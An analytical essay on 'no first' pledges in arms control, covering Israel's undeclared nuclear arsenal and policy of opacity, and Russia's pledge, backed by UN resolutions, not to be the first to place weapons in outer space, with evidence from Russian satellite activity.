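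Officials who believed it was a test disagreed about who had carried it out. Some Americans privately blamed Israel, and one theory is that Israel and South Africa worked together. Cohen argues that Israel had a motive if it was developing a thermonuclear weapon, because designers normally need to test the first stage, which sets off the second. This makes an Israeli test more plausible, but it is not evidence that one happened.

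If the test was Israel's, Israel could still argue that it kept its pledge, because the explosion took place far from the Middle East and Israel never announced it. Cohen has written that a first *full-yield* test marks the move from secrecy to the public phase, which might excuse a small one. Krepon calls this reasoning tortured, since India, Pakistan and North Korea have all tested at less than full yield. His objection is a good one, because if small tests don't count, a country could prove that its weapons work and still claim that it has not introduced them.

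Israel would have had no such excuse under the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which forbids nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. Israel is a party to the treaty, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Arsenal and Missile Types*. An atmospheric test anywhere, announced or not, would have broken it.

On 5 October 1986 the *Sunday Times* of London published the account of Mordechai Vanunu, a former technician at Dimona. He had taken 58 photographs, including some of a full-scale model of a hydrogen bomb and of the sealed boxes in which workers shaped plutonium. Some experts concluded that Israel had built 100 to 200 weapons. Peres, by then prime minister, told his cabinet the same day that "We will not be the first to introduce nuclear weapons into the area", and the foreign ministry issued an identical statement. No minister commented, according to the Jewish Telegraphic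 Agency's *Peres* (1986).

Peres could repeat the promise because a leak by a technician is not an official acknowledgement. Vanunu's photographs were strong evidence that Israel possessed weapons, but under Rabin's definition possession did not matter. The Nuclear Threat Initiative judges that the disclosures had remarkably little effect on Israeli policy. They did not lead Israelis to question the programme seriously, and foreign governments did not make a political issue of them.

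Israeli politicians have since come closer to an admission. The members of Congress cite three examples in their letter, which they wrote to persuade Washington to drop its silence:

- On 11 December 2006 Prime Minister Ehud Olmert told a German television channel that Iran was aspiring to have nuclear weapons "as America, France, Israel, Russia".
- In October 2023 Tally Gotliv, a member of parliament from the ruling Likud party, called for the use of the Jericho missile and wrote "Doomsday weapon!"
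- In November 2023 the heritage minister, Amichai Eliyahu, told a radio interviewer that a nuclear strike on Gaza was "one of the possibilities".

Olmert's remark is the most serious of the three because only he was speaking as head of the government. Gotliv labelled her post as her own opinion and, in the words the letter quotes, did not say that the missile carried a nuclear warhead. Eliyahu's remark makes sense only if Israel has a bomb, but a heritage minister would be unlikely to announce one. If a careless sentence from a prime minister counts as public acknowledgement, Olmert may have broken the pledge under Rabin's definition. His successor, Benjamin Netanyahu, continued to treat the pledge as current policy.

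### The case that the vague promise worked

Israel's practice of neither confirming nor denying that it has nuclear weapons is known as opacity, or *amimut* in Hebrew. E-International Relations' *Israel’s Posture of Nuclear Ambiguity* calls it a "diplomatic fiction" and argues that it eased American pressure to disarm, reduced demands that Israel sign the NPT, and gave Arab states less reason to build their own bombs. Arab leaders probably knew about the arsenal, but opacity let them tolerate it. An announcement would have been a public challenge. Mark Fitzpatrick, in a commentary for the Stimson Center, likewise suggests that a declaration might have forced Arab governments to respond.

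Israel's attacks on two reactors offer some support for this idea. In 1981 Israel bombed Iraq's Osiraq reactor, defended the attack in public and met an international outcry. In 2007 it bombed a suspected reactor in Syria, which it did not admit until 2018. Syria covered up what had stood there, and no comparable outcry followed. Israel's silence seems to have made it easier for Syria not to retaliate, though Syria also wanted to hide the reactor.

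Opacity also suited Washington, which could avoid punishing an ally for something neither government admitted. Successive presidents have put part of this understanding in writing. TRT World's *Israel should declare its nukes*, an opinion article from Turkey's state broadcaster, cites a *New Yorker* report that Bill Clinton signed the first such letter in connection with the Wye River negotiations of 1998. The letter assured Israel that American arms-control initiatives would not "detract" from its "deterrent" capabilities. An Israeli delegation came to ask for Donald Trump's signature soon after he took office in 2017, evidently because Israel did not think an earlier president's word would bind him.

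The pledge also had a limit that outsiders could observe, which was no nuclear testing, and Israel has apparently kept to it. Unless the 1979 flash was an Israeli test, Israel has gone more than half a century without one. It signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996 but has not ratified it, and is the only nuclear-armed state outside the NPT to have signed. Arab governments or Washington would have found an open test difficult to ignore.

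Most of these benefits come from Israel's silence, which it could have kept without promising anything. But the promise gave officials a better answer than "no comment". In 2011, when a CNN interviewer asked Netanyahu to confirm that Israel had no nuclear weapons, he replied only that Israel's policy was not to be the first to introduce them into the region. In a later CNN interview he made this promise about future conduct sound like a denial, saying "we won't be the first to introduce it, so we haven't introduced it". Krepon thinks foreign governments have willingly suspended their disbelief because the formula serves many purposes.

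### The case against it

To an ordinary listener, a promise not to introduce nuclear weapons sounds like a promise not to have them. Israel built its arsenal while repeating that promise, so the pledge failed to do what many people would have assumed it was for. Defenders can reply that it was never meant to prevent an arsenal, but that helps Israel's reputation for honesty only if the other side knew this. American officials found out in 1968, but the public did not hear Rabin's definition from its own leaders.

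Opacity also gives Israel a reason to refuse inspections, since inspectors who found warheads would end it. Even when Israel let Americans into Dimona in the 1960s, it showed them a mock control room and walled up the lifts to the underground reprocessing plant, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative. Israel has since opposed a treaty to stop the production of plutonium and highly enriched uranium for weapons, partly because it would undermine opacity, and Netanyahu's position in 1998 was that "we will never sign". An unconditional promise not to possess weapons would have been easier to check, but Israel would have had to disarm before it could truthfully make one.

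Arab governments object mainly to the double standard. Egypt and Iran first proposed a nuclear-weapon-free zone in the Middle East in 1974, and in 1990 President Hosni Mubarak of Egypt widened the idea to all weapons of mass destruction. If Israel's promise means that it has no nuclear weapons, it would lose little by joining such a zone. Israel says that it supports a zone but that peace must come first. Arab states have generally replied that peace will be possible only after Israel gives up the right to have nuclear weapons.

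The Arab states also used their influence over the NPT to press for a Middle Eastern zone free of weapons of mass destruction. Shimon Stein describes the campaign in *Another Arab Bid to Establish a Weapons of Mass Destruction Free Zone*, a 2019 commentary for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies. In 1995 the Arab states would not agree to extend the treaty until its members adopted a resolution on the zone. Israel joined five preparatory meetings with some Arab states in 2013 and 2014, but the talks broke down. The treaty's 2015 review conference ended without a final document because the United States rejected Egypt's text on the zone. When a UN conference on the zone opened in November 2019, Israel and the United States stayed away, objecting that the Arab League was trying to impose terms.

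Rabin answered the charge of a double standard by telling WGBH that an Arab signature on the NPT meant little, because Iraq had signed it and tried to build a bomb anyway. He wanted a regional agreement in which Israel and its neighbours made commitments directly to one another and agreed on their own means of supervision. Fitzpatrick partly agrees, pointing out that Iraq, Iran, Libya and Syria all began weapons programmes after joining the treaty. Their cheating explains why Israel distrusted other states' promises, but it gives those states no reason to trust Israel's.

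### Why no neighbour has built a bomb

The most important claim made for opacity is that it kept other states in the region from following Israel in acquiring nuclear weapons. No other Middle Eastern state has acquired one, but several have tried. The table lists their motives, drawn from Fitzpatrick's account, and what most plausibly stopped them.

| State | Was Israel's arsenal a motive? | What stopped or delayed the effort |
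|---|---|---|
| Egypt | Yes, in the 1960s | Its own decision not to continue |
| Iraq | Yes at first, later mainly rivalry with Iran | Israel's strike of 1981, then the Gulf War and UN inspectors |
| Libya | Yes, from the 1980s | An agreement with the United States and Britain in 2003 |
| Syria | Yes | Israel's strike of 2007 |
| Iran | At most a secondary one at the start, greater now | Sanctions, sabotage, diplomacy and the strikes of 2025 and 2026 |

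Egypt is the only case that Israel's opacity explains at all well. Egyptian leaders chose to campaign against Israel's weapons instead of matching them. That choice might have been harder to defend at home if Israel had announced an arsenal. But E-International Relations attributes the decision to "rational calculations", and Egypt had other reasons for restraint, including its 1979 peace treaty with Israel. Libya and Syria pursued weapons despite Israel's silence, in large part because of Israel's arsenal.

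The strikes probably did more than opacity to keep Israel's monopoly, but their record is mixed too. Within months of the raid on Osiraq, Iraq had secretly revived its programme, and by 1991 it was much larger than before. War and inspections ended it. The Syrian strike was more clearly a success, since Israel destroyed the reactor while the programme was still young.

The strikes also made the promise easier to keep. Israel's policy of attacking hostile states that try to develop weapons of mass destruction is called the Begin doctrine, after the prime minister who ordered the 1981 raid. Rabin stated both policies together in his WGBH interview, saying that Israel would not be the first to introduce nuclear weapons and would, as far as possible, prevent Arab states at war with it from introducing them. By stopping its rivals, Israel kept its own pledge from lapsing and never had to decide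 how to respond to an open nuclear rival. Few states that promise not to be first can stop their rivals from going first in this way.

Iran's experience may have taught other governments that being close to having a bomb is dangerous. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* (2026) finds that Iran's ability to build one quickly did not deter major attacks by Israel and later the United States, and that Iran became less secure as its capability grew between 2023 and 2025. This evidence covers one country over two years, when Iran was also losing regional allies. Governments that draw the same conclusion might avoid nuclear weapons work or hide it better. Chatham House's *Israel’s strikes might accelerate Iran’s race towards nuclear weapons* (2025) warned that many in Tehran would urge a redoubled effort after the strikes.

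INSS's *Nuclear Ambiguity at a Decision Point* (2025) reports that two months after the strikes of June 2025, Netanyahu confirmed that Iran still had 400 kilograms of enriched uranium, though he said that this alone was not enough to make weapons. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why Israel's security doctrine won't help it achieve strategic stability* (2025) judges it premature to call the campaign a success by the doctrine's standard, the destruction of Iran's nuclear programme.

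### The pledge after the wars with Iran

The United States and Israel went to war against Iran together on 28 February 2026. Iran targeted the nuclear site at Dimona with missiles, injuring more than 100 people in the area, according to Ahram Online's *Israel wants to destroy Iran’s nuclear program*. The joint war and the attack on Dimona made American silence about Israel's weapons harder to defend.

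At a hearing on 25 March, Representative Joaquin Castro asked Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, what nuclear capabilities Israel had, and DiNanno said he could not answer. On 4 May Castro and his colleagues sent their letter to Secretary of State Marco Rubio. They asked what weapons Israel had, whether it had told Washington when it might use them, and who had forbidden officials to discuss them. They wanted the same openness about Israel as about Britain, India or North Korea.

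The State Department's reply referred them to the government of Israel, according to Castro's office in *Castro Demands Answers from Secretary Rubio on Israel's Nuclear Capabilities*. On 3 June, Rubio told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that "most of the world assesses that they do" have nuclear weapons, but that Israel had never acknowledged it. He called the silence a feature of American foreign policy and offered to answer more fully in a classified setting, according to *Rubio dodges Israel nuclear question, pushes for ‘classified’ setting* (Aydogan, 2026).

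Some scholars think that opacity is weakening. Yonatan Touval, of the Israeli foreign policy institute Mitvim, argued this in *The Iran War Is Eroding Israel's Nuclear Ambiguity* (2026), quoting Cohen's view that the letter broke a half-century-old taboo in American politics. Cohen is right about who is willing to raise the subject, but what officials will admit has changed much less. In December 2006 Robert Gates, about to become defence secretary, told a Senate hearing that Iran was surrounded by nuclear powers, including "the Israelis to the west", which was plainer than anything Rubio said twenty years later.

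Neither country has changed its official policy. Rostampour (2026), in *Democratic Lawmakers Challenge U.S. Policy on Israeli Nuclear Weapons*, calls the letter a rare challenge and describes Israel as still neither confirming nor denying that it has nuclear weapons. It is less clear whether Israeli leaders still use the pledge's old wording. Netanyahu's two answers on CNN are the best-known recent examples, and both predate the wars.

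People with opposite aims are now pressing Israel to end its nuclear opacity. Joseph Cirincione, an American arms-control analyst, accepts that opacity may once have relieved pressure on Arab states to copy Israel, but he argues in *Time to Stop Pretending Israel Does Not Have Nuclear Weapons* that it no longer makes sense. The BESA Center, an Israeli research institute, recommends "selective nuclear disclosure" in *Creating Israel's National Security Strategy* so that the weapons can deter large attacks with conventional missiles or with chemical and biological weapons. Such an official disclosure could break Israel's promise, which has no exit clause, even on Rabin's narrow definition.

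An Iranian bomb might not settle the question, because Israel's pledge would not necessarily lapse. Many experts expect that Israel would then give up opacity, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. But if Iran neither tested nor announced its bomb, it would not have introduced nuclear weapons on Rabin's definition, and Israel would still be bound. An Israeli government is unlikely to apply so lenient a definition to Iran. During the diplomacy of the early 2010s, the Israeli minister Yuval Steinitz wanted to draw the line at 250 to 300 kilograms of uranium enriched to 20 percent, well before Iran had a weapon.

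## Reading what a pledge covers: Russia's initiative on weapons in space

Israeli officials never wrote down which act they meant by "introduce". Russia's space pledge does not define "place" or "weapon" either, but a draft treaty written by Russia and China defines both. This makes the space pledge easier to examine, because readers can apply the treaty's definitions to real hardware and see what the pledge would rule out.

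### From Andropov's promise to the General Assembly

The promise is older than 2004. In March 1983 President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a programme to develop defences, some of them in space, against ballistic missiles. That August the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, proposed a treaty against using or threatening force in, into or from space. He also announced that the Soviet Union would not be the first country to put anti-satellite weapons there, according to the CIA's 1986 paper *Soviet Proposals to Restrict SDI Activities*.

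By then the Soviet Union had arguably already gone first. *Arms Control in Outer Space* (Ford, 2020) recounts that President Carter complained to Leonid Brezhnev in November 1977 about Soviet anti-satellite tests in space. Christopher Ford was a US assistant secretary of state when he wrote the paper, and a harsh critic of Russia's proposals. Carter was worried about a co-orbital weapon, which enters orbit and approaches its target from there. If testing such a weapon counts as putting it in space, Andropov was promising not to be the first to do something his own country had done years before. Perhaps he meant only that the Soviet Union would not station these weapons in orbit permanently, or perhaps he wanted a fresh start. Today's pledges have no starting date either, so a government looking for an excuse could count the Soviet tests as the first placement and claim that its own pledge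 had never restrained it.

The United States and the Soviet Union tried to negotiate limits on anti-satellite weapons in 1978 and 1979. They had trouble with the definitions, and Moscow insisted that any agreement cover the American space shuttle. The shuttle was a transport vehicle, so Moscow was presumably judging it by what it could do to a satellite rather than by its intended purpose. Ford adds that the Soviet Union was secretly developing its own shuttle during the talks.

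In 1985 Soviet negotiators proposed to ban "space-strike arms", which meant all space-based weapons and any weapon on land, at sea or in the air that could hit an object in orbit. The following year they offered definitions of narrower terms, including "mockup" and "test model", to avoid misunderstandings. They also looked for a limit that each side could check from a distance. Mikhail Gorbachev argued that satellites able to read car licence plates could certainly monitor weapons tests held outside a laboratory.

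Soviet diplomats had already worked out both a definition that included ground-based missiles and a limit that outsiders could observe. Russia used neither when it renewed Andropov's promise in October 2004. It extended the promise from anti-satellite weapons to weapons of any kind, but the promise still covered only weapons placed in space.

Russia and China had begun promoting a treaty two years earlier. In 2008 they brought a full draft of the Treaty on the Prevention of the Placement of Weapons in Outer Space (PPWT) to the Conference on Disarmament, a negotiating forum in Geneva that works by consensus. They updated the draft in June 2014. Russia then took its pledge to the UN General Assembly, which adopted a resolution supporting it on 2 December 2014. The Assembly has adopted another every year since, making twelve by the end of 2025.

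### The resolution of 2025, clause by clause

The twelfth is resolution 80/20, which the UN General Assembly adopted on 1 December 2025. It has seven operative clauses, the numbered paragraphs that follow the preamble.

| Clause | What the Assembly does | What the clause leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reaffirms that preventing an arms race in space is important and urgent | What any state should do about it |
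| 2 | Gives the Conference on Disarmament the main role in negotiating an agreement | What happens if the Conference cannot agree |
| 3 | Urges an early start to work based on the PPWT | Whether the PPWT's definitions apply in the meantime |
| 4 | Stresses that other measures may help until there is a treaty | Which measures |
| 5 | Supports efforts to spread the promise not to be the first to place "weapons of any kind" | What counts as a weapon, and what counts as placing one |
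| 6 | Encourages states to consider making the promise | Whether they make it, and in what words |
| 7 | Puts the subject on the next session's agenda | |

The actual request, in clause 6, is very mild. The Assembly encourages all states, especially spacefaring ones, "to consider the possibility of upholding, as appropriate, a political commitment" not to be first. A state that considers this and decides against it has done everything the Assembly asked. Voting for the resolution is therefore not the same as making the pledge.

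Clauses 3 and 4 present the pledge as a stopgap. Parties to the PPWT would undertake not to place weapons in space at all, even if other states had already done so. Until then, the draft treaty contains the closest thing the pledge has to definitions, but the resolution does not oblige states making the pledge to use them. A government accused of placing a weapon in space could therefore rely on the definitions only if they helped its case.

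Diplomats have spent little of their voting time on these gaps. When the draft came before the Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, in November 2025, members held a separate vote on only one paragraph. It was in the preamble and concerned "a community of shared future for humankind", a phrase China often uses in its foreign policy. India asked for the vote because not everyone had agreed to the language, and the committee kept the paragraph.

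### What the draft treaty counts as a weapon

The Russian and Chinese ambassadors sent the current version of the PPWT to the Conference in 2014 (Borodavkin and Wu (2014), in *Letter dated 10 June 2014*). Two of the definitions in its first article matter most for the pledge:

- A device is "placed in outer space" if it "orbits the Earth at least once", if it follows part of such an orbit before leaving it, or if it stays permanently in space or on another celestial body.
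- A "weapon in outer space" is a device placed there, or a component of one, that someone has "produced or converted to destroy, damage or disrupt the normal functioning" of objects in space, in the atmosphere or on the ground. Devices made to harm people, or the parts of the biosphere that people depend on, count too.

The weapon may work by "any principles of physics", so the term covers lasers and radio jammers as well as guns. Reaching Critical Will's *Russia and China table new draft treaty to prevent weapons in space* reports that the 2014 version also dropped the earlier draft's definition of "outer space". This does little harm, because a test based on orbits avoids the old argument about how high space begins.

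The definition of a weapon is more of a problem because it depends on what the makers intended, and other governments can see where a satellite goes but not its intended use. Liu, in slides defending the treaty, describes its aim as banning behaviour "rather than the weapon itself". This is a fair account of the treaty's duties, which concern placing weapons and using force, but determining whether a state has placed a weapon still requires knowing what the object is for.

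The following table applies the two definitions to four objects, assuming that each carries conventional arms or none.

| Object | Placed in outer space? | Weapon in outer space? | Would the pledge cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile launched from the ground at a satellite | No | No | No |
| Inspection satellite that can ram another | Yes | Only if its makers or operators adapted it for ramming | Depends on purpose |
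| Satellite that fires a projectile | Yes | Yes, if the projectile is meant to cause damage | Probably |
| Orbiting interceptor for ballistic missiles | Yes, after one orbit at most | Yes | Yes |

The ground-launched missile does not count as placed in space because it strikes and falls back without entering orbit. Under the draft treaty, firing it at another party's satellite would still be a forbidden use of force. But the draft defines "use of force" as damage to another state's object, so a government could test the missile on its own satellite. China did this in 2007, when it destroyed a defunct weather satellite and left a large cloud of debris. Both the 2008 draft, which China co-wrote, and the 2014 version would have allowed another such test. The Space Review points out that the treaty also protects only the satellites of states that join it. The pledge is narrower still, since it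 has no rule about using force.

Whether an inspection satellite counts as a weapon depends on its purpose. Ford argues that anything able to manoeuvre in space can serve as a weapon, because even a slight collision at orbital speed can wreck a satellite. Spacecraft that refuel or repair others need the same abilities as spacecraft that attack them, so the treaty would ban useful civilian machines if it defined weapons by ability. Because it goes by purpose instead, an owner can escape the ban by describing a satellite as an inspector. The word "converted" does not help much. If ordering an ordinary inspection satellite to ram another counts as converting it, the satellite becomes a weapon only as the attack begins, which is too late for a pledge about placement to prevent the attack.

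A satellite that fires a projectile is harder to pass off as peaceful, though satellites do release smaller satellites for peaceful reasons. The United States has accused Russia of already having such a weapon in orbit. The definition makes no exception for defensive weapons, since a gun meant for use against attackers is still built to destroy. The treaty does preserve the right of self-defence, but the sensible reading is that this covers what a state may do when attacked. If it also allowed defensive weapons in orbit, almost any weapon would qualify and the ban would prohibit almost nothing.

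Orbiting interceptors, which the United States plans to build, are the clearest case of a weapon the pledge would cover. Their purpose is to destroy missiles, and governments that want missile defences usually advertise that purpose. Even a test model would count as placed in space after one full orbit, but a test flight that never entered orbit would not count.

Ford concludes that Russia and China designed their proposals to ban the weapons they fear America might build while keeping their own ground-based missiles, lasers and jammers. The four objects support his claim about the proposals' effect, but they don't show whether it was deliberate. Leaving out ground-based weapons also benefits the United States, which Defense News noted has tested ground-launched anti-satellite missiles.

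### What the Outer Space Treaty already forbids

The PPWT's preamble restates the Outer Space Treaty's ban on weapons of mass destruction, which covers orbit, the Moon and other celestial bodies. The ban depends on what an object carries, regardless of how its owner plans to use it.

If any of the three satellites in the table carried a nuclear warhead, its owner would break the 1967 treaty, even if another state had put a nuclear weapon in orbit first. That first placement would end other states' pledges of no first placement, but the treaty would still bind them. Neither the treaty nor the pledge covers a nuclear missile that passes through space without entering orbit, although the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which China has not signed, forbids its parties to explode one there.

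The PPWT would also create a body to judge violations and a procedure for withdrawal, both of which the pledge lacks. An "executive organization" could hear complaints, decide whether a party had broken the treaty, and take an unresolved dispute to the General Assembly or the Security Council. In the Security Council, Russia, China and the United States could each veto action against themselves. A party could withdraw on six months' notice, but it would have to explain why.

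None of this is in force. The treaty needs 20 ratifications, including those of all five permanent members of the Security Council, so the United States can keep it from taking effect by not ratifying it.

### Votes for the resolution and states that made the pledge

Many more states vote for the resolution than make the promise. In December 2015, 129 states voted for it, according to TASS, and the United States, Ukraine and Georgia voted against. Israel had also opposed it in committee. European Union members abstained, as they had the year before. The later figures come from United Nations records: *In Nearly 50 Separate Recorded Votes, First Committee Approves 15 Drafts* for 2024, the automatic transcript *First Committee, 24th plenary meeting* (2025), and *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* for the final vote of 2025.

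| Vote | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Committee, 2024 | 123 | 52 | 6 |
| First Committee, November 2025 | 121 | 52 | 5 |
| General Assembly, December 2025 | 123 | 52 | 5 |

Support has fallen slightly in ten years, but the opposition has grown from a handful of states to 52. The five states that abstained in December 2025 were Argentina, Côte d'Ivoire, Panama, Papua New Guinea and Switzerland. None of them belongs to the European Union, so most EU members must have moved from abstaining to voting no.

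The number of states making the pledge has also grown. In 2015 the Russian Foreign Ministry named eleven countries that had joined Russia in the pledge, and the 2025 resolution lists 37 states, including Russia. Argentina is on that list but abstained, so at most 36 of the 123 states that voted for the resolution had made the pledge themselves, and at least 87 had not.

The promise hardly constrains most of the 37. Russia is the only one with a long record of launching satellites on its own rockets, and a country that cannot reach orbit gives up nothing by promising not to be the first to put weapons there. Such pledges may help to establish a norm, but they do little to reassure a government worried about the United States or China, neither of which has joined.

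China's absence is the more surprising of the two. It co-wrote the PPWT and originally co-authored the resolution with Russia and Brazil. Interfax's *UN GA committee approves 3 resolutions against space arms race* still names China as a co-author in 2018, along with Egypt and North Korea, which are not on the list either. Ford wrote in 2020 that China had refused to make the commitment and that this might be telling, but he cited no explanation from China.

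China can hardly object to such pledges in principle, because it has promised since 1964 never to be the first to use nuclear weapons. It may prefer a binding treaty, but Russia says it does too and has still made the pledge. The simplest guess is that China does not want to limit itself while the United States remains free. It can support the idea by backing the resolution without making the pledge itself.

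Russia raised the subject again in the First Committee on 21 October 2026. Konstantin Vorontsov of the Russian Foreign Ministry called for legal obligations not to place weapons of any kind in space, and the initiative still had 37 states, according to РИА Новости's *Россия предлагает ООН принять обязательства о неразмещении оружия в космосе* (2026). The obligation he described was unconditional, unlike the pledge Russia has been collecting signatures for.

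### The objections and Russia's replies

American officials have made the same three complaints for more than a decade. In 2015 the US delegate Robert Wood told the First Committee that states would not have "any mutual understanding of the operative terminology", that nobody could verify the commitment, and that Russia had ignored ground-based weapons (*U.S. Rejects Russia-Led UN Proposal to Limit Militarization of Space*, The Moscow Times). A year earlier, after a review of the updated PPWT, he called it "fundamentally flawed", according to SpaceNews.

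By November 2025 the United States was objecting jointly with Britain and France. The French delegate told the committee on behalf of all three that neither the PPWT nor the no first placement pledge defined a weapon in outer space. The PPWT does contain a definition, though it is fair to object that nobody can apply it to an inspection satellite without knowing the owner's purpose. The three countries were right that the pledge has no definition. This omission could do real damage, because a government that mistook a rival's inspection satellite for a weapon could conclude in good faith that its own pledge had lapsed.

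Ford goes further and argues that no definition could work, because any wording would either ban essential civilian technology or miss whole categories of weapons. He cites a UN expert group that concluded in 1993 that space technologies are harmful or harmless depending on how people use them. This argument is persuasive for satellites that can ram others, but much less so for orbiting interceptors, which are weapons on any ordinary reading. A ban could be worth having even if it covered only the obvious cases.

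The pledge does not define "weapon" or "placement", though the Soviet negotiators of 1986 tried to define their terms. They were negotiating over a treaty, and a political promise may need less precision. But each government has to settle disputes about the pledge's wording for itself, whereas the PPWT would create a body to settle disputes about its own.

Britain sponsors the Western alternative, which is based on "responsible behaviours", also a vague term. The First Committee approved its 2024 text by 166 votes to 8, with Russia and China among those against. Pakistan complained the following year that, without verifiable criteria, states could use the labels "responsible" and "irresponsible" for political ends. But a rule about conduct has one practical advantage, because other states can often see a dangerous manoeuvre without knowing what the satellite was built for.

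The two sides are closer on verification than they sound. The PPWT's sponsors recognised the need for it but left it to a possible later protocol, with voluntary confidence-building measures in the meantime. Ford considers close inspection of the thousands of objects in orbit unfeasible. If he is right, a protocol would not solve the treaty's verification problem, but other agreements about objects in orbit would face much the same problem. Russia blames its opponents for the lack of progress. In 2023 its delegate told the First Committee that Western countries had avoided or blocked discussion of a treaty for 15 years, according to the United Nations' *Consensus Scuttled in First Committee over Two Competing Draft Resolutions*.

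Russia has responded to the objection about ground-based weapons by saying it wants to restrict much more than placement. Vorontsov (2025), in *Statement by the Deputy Head of the Delegation of the Russian Federation*, proposed that states should not create or test space weapons for use against satellites, and should eliminate any they already had. He also wanted states to stop damaging one another's satellites or changing their paths without consent. If "space weapons" includes missiles on the ground, these proposals would answer the objection, but he did not define the term. The proposals are also not part of the pledge, so a state can make the pledge and keep building ground-launched missiles.

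Other governments object to the word "first". New Zealand voted against the resolution in 2025 partly because the focus on a first placement "risks implying tacit approval for second and subsequent placements". Mexico voted in favour but denied that its vote recognised a right to place weapons in space once another state had done so, or in response to an attack. Costa Rica, which also voted yes, considers such weapons unacceptable whether a state is the first, second or third to place them. These countries want an unconditional ban, and they disagree about whether a conditional promise is a step towards one. India calls the pledge a useful initial step but no substitute for binding law.

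Vorontsov makes a similar case, describing the pledge as a "self-restriction" on the way to a treaty. This would be more convincing if the pledge were clearly connected to the treaty. A state can make the pledge without agreeing to negotiate on the PPWT, and the pledge doesn't require it to accept an unconditional ban later. After more than twenty years, 36 states besides Russia have made the pledge, and the treaty is still a draft.

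Switzerland abstained in 2025 because of the conduct of the resolution's promoter, which better drafting would not change. The Swiss delegate told the committee that the promoter had been testing weapons for use against satellites, and that this was inconsistent with the resolution's stated goal.

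## Checking whether a pledge is kept: the evidence from orbit

The anti-satellite tests that Switzerland complained about would break Russia's pledge only if they placed a weapon in orbit before anyone else had. To judge that, another government needs to know what was in orbit when Russia made its promise in 2004 and what Russia has put there since.

### Whether "first" was still open in 2004

Porteous (2025), in *Modern arms control verification for the Outer Space Treaty*, recounts that the United States exploded a 1.4-megaton nuclear weapon 400 kilometres above the Pacific on 8 July 1962. The test, called Starfish Prime, took place long before anyone made a pledge about space, and it damaged or destroyed eight of the 24 satellites then in orbit. But the warhead never entered orbit, so it would not count as a placement under the Russian-Chinese draft treaty. Two American systems of the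 1960s that aimed nuclear-armed missiles at satellites from the ground would not count either.

The Soviet co-orbital weapon that President Carter complained about in 1977 is a better candidate, since any that circled the Earth once would meet the draft treaty's definition. The Soviet military station Salyut 3 reportedly carried a gun in the mid-1970s. If it did, it would be an even clearer case, because the station stayed in orbit for months.

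Given such precedents, Russia's pledge, like Andropov's in 1983, makes more sense if "first" means first after the pledge was made, or first while nobody else has a weapon in orbit. If a rival put a weapon in orbit, the pledge would lapse permanently under the first reading, but under the second it would bind again once that weapon came down.

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty prohibited missile interceptors in space until the United States withdrew from it in 2002, as Michael Gleason of the Aerospace Corporation, a nonprofit that advises the US government, points out. Russia made its pledge two years later and may well have expected the next weapon in orbit to be American. If so, a promise not to be first would have seemed to give up little.

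### Russian satellites that fire objects and follow others

The best-documented accusation concerns an event in 2017, when a Russian satellite, Cosmos 2519, released a smaller one, Cosmos 2521. The smaller satellite manoeuvred around another satellite, then launched an object of its own at a relative speed of about 250 kilometres per hour. Ford (2026), in *On Nuclear Testing and Outer Space Security*, concludes that Cosmos 2521 could position itself near a satellite and "fire a projectile". He adds that anyone can look up the orbits on Space-Track, a website that publishes the US military's tracking data.

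The speed is the most suspicious part. Satellites also launch smaller satellites for peaceful reasons, but usually at little more than walking pace. It is reasonable to infer that the object's makers built it to cause damage, but the tracking data show only that it left another object quickly.

Russia appears to have done something similar again. The US Space Force's *Space Threat Fact Sheet*, current as of July 2026, alleges that a Russian satellite ejected an object near another Russian satellite during a weapons test. This is probably the July 2020 event, which US Space Command called an anti-satellite test at the time. The satellites belong to the Nivelir programme. Officially, they monitor other objects in space, but The Space Review's *The successful development of Russia’s counterspace activities in LEO and GEO* counts them as co-orbital weapons. Monitoring would explain the close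 approaches, but not ejecting an object at high speed.

The Space Force lists "probable" prototypes of orbital anti-satellite weapons that Russia launched in 2017, 2019, 2022, 2024 and 2025. It says Russia put the last four into orbits matching those of American national security satellites. A matching orbit lets one satellite stay close to another or approach it at short notice, which would be as useful for spying as for an attack. In *Verification Without a Treaty*, a 2025 report for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, Patton and Podvig find it hard to imagine a harmless mission that would require one satellite to trail another. But they accept that approaching a satellite to gather intelligence may fall within the limits of normal military activity.

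In late May 2026, four Russian military satellites moved into the orbital plane of ICEYE-X36, a Finnish company's radar satellite that supplies images to Ukraine. Juliana Suess discusses the possible motives in *Checkmate?*, a commentary for RUSI, the British defence institute where she works. Changing an orbital plane uses a lot of fuel, so she doubts that Russia only wanted to frighten the operator. She also thinks a physical attack is unlikely. Her best guess is that Russia wanted to interfere with the satellite's data, at least temporarily.

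The draft treaty's definition of a weapon includes anything made to disrupt another object's normal functioning, so the four satellites would be weapons if Russia built them to jam ICEYE-X36, but not if they can only listen to its signals. Russia declared that the satellites had a military purpose, but outsiders do not know what equipment they carry. ICEYE-X36 does not appear to have moved.

### The nuclear accusation and the veto of April 2024

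The United States began warning in February 2024 that Russia was developing a nuclear weapon for use against satellites. Analysts connect the programme with Cosmos 2553, which Russia launched in February 2022. CSIS's *The Nuclear Option* (2024) transcribes a public event on 3 May 2024 at which Mallory Stewart, an assistant secretary of state, described a satellite that matched Cosmos 2553. She said that no other spacecraft used its region of space. Russia had said the satellite was testing electronics in high radiation, but Stewart replied that the radiation there was too weak for the accelerated tests Russia described.

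Stewart's argument casts doubt on Russia's explanation but does not show that the satellite is connected to a bomb. She added that Russia had not yet deployed the weapon. Minutes earlier her host, John Hamre, an experienced former defence official, had told the same audience that "we think Russia has put a nuclear device in orbit". He had described a weapon under development as one already in space. A government that made the same mistake could conclude that its pledge had lapsed.

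President Putin has denied the accusation. By 2026 American officials had still not claimed that Russia had placed the weapon in space. Ford quotes the head of US Space Command as warning that the Russians were "thinking about" it, and the Space Force describes a satellite under development. If they are right, Russia has broken neither its pledge nor the Outer Space Treaty, since both restrict placing a weapon in space but not developing one on the ground.

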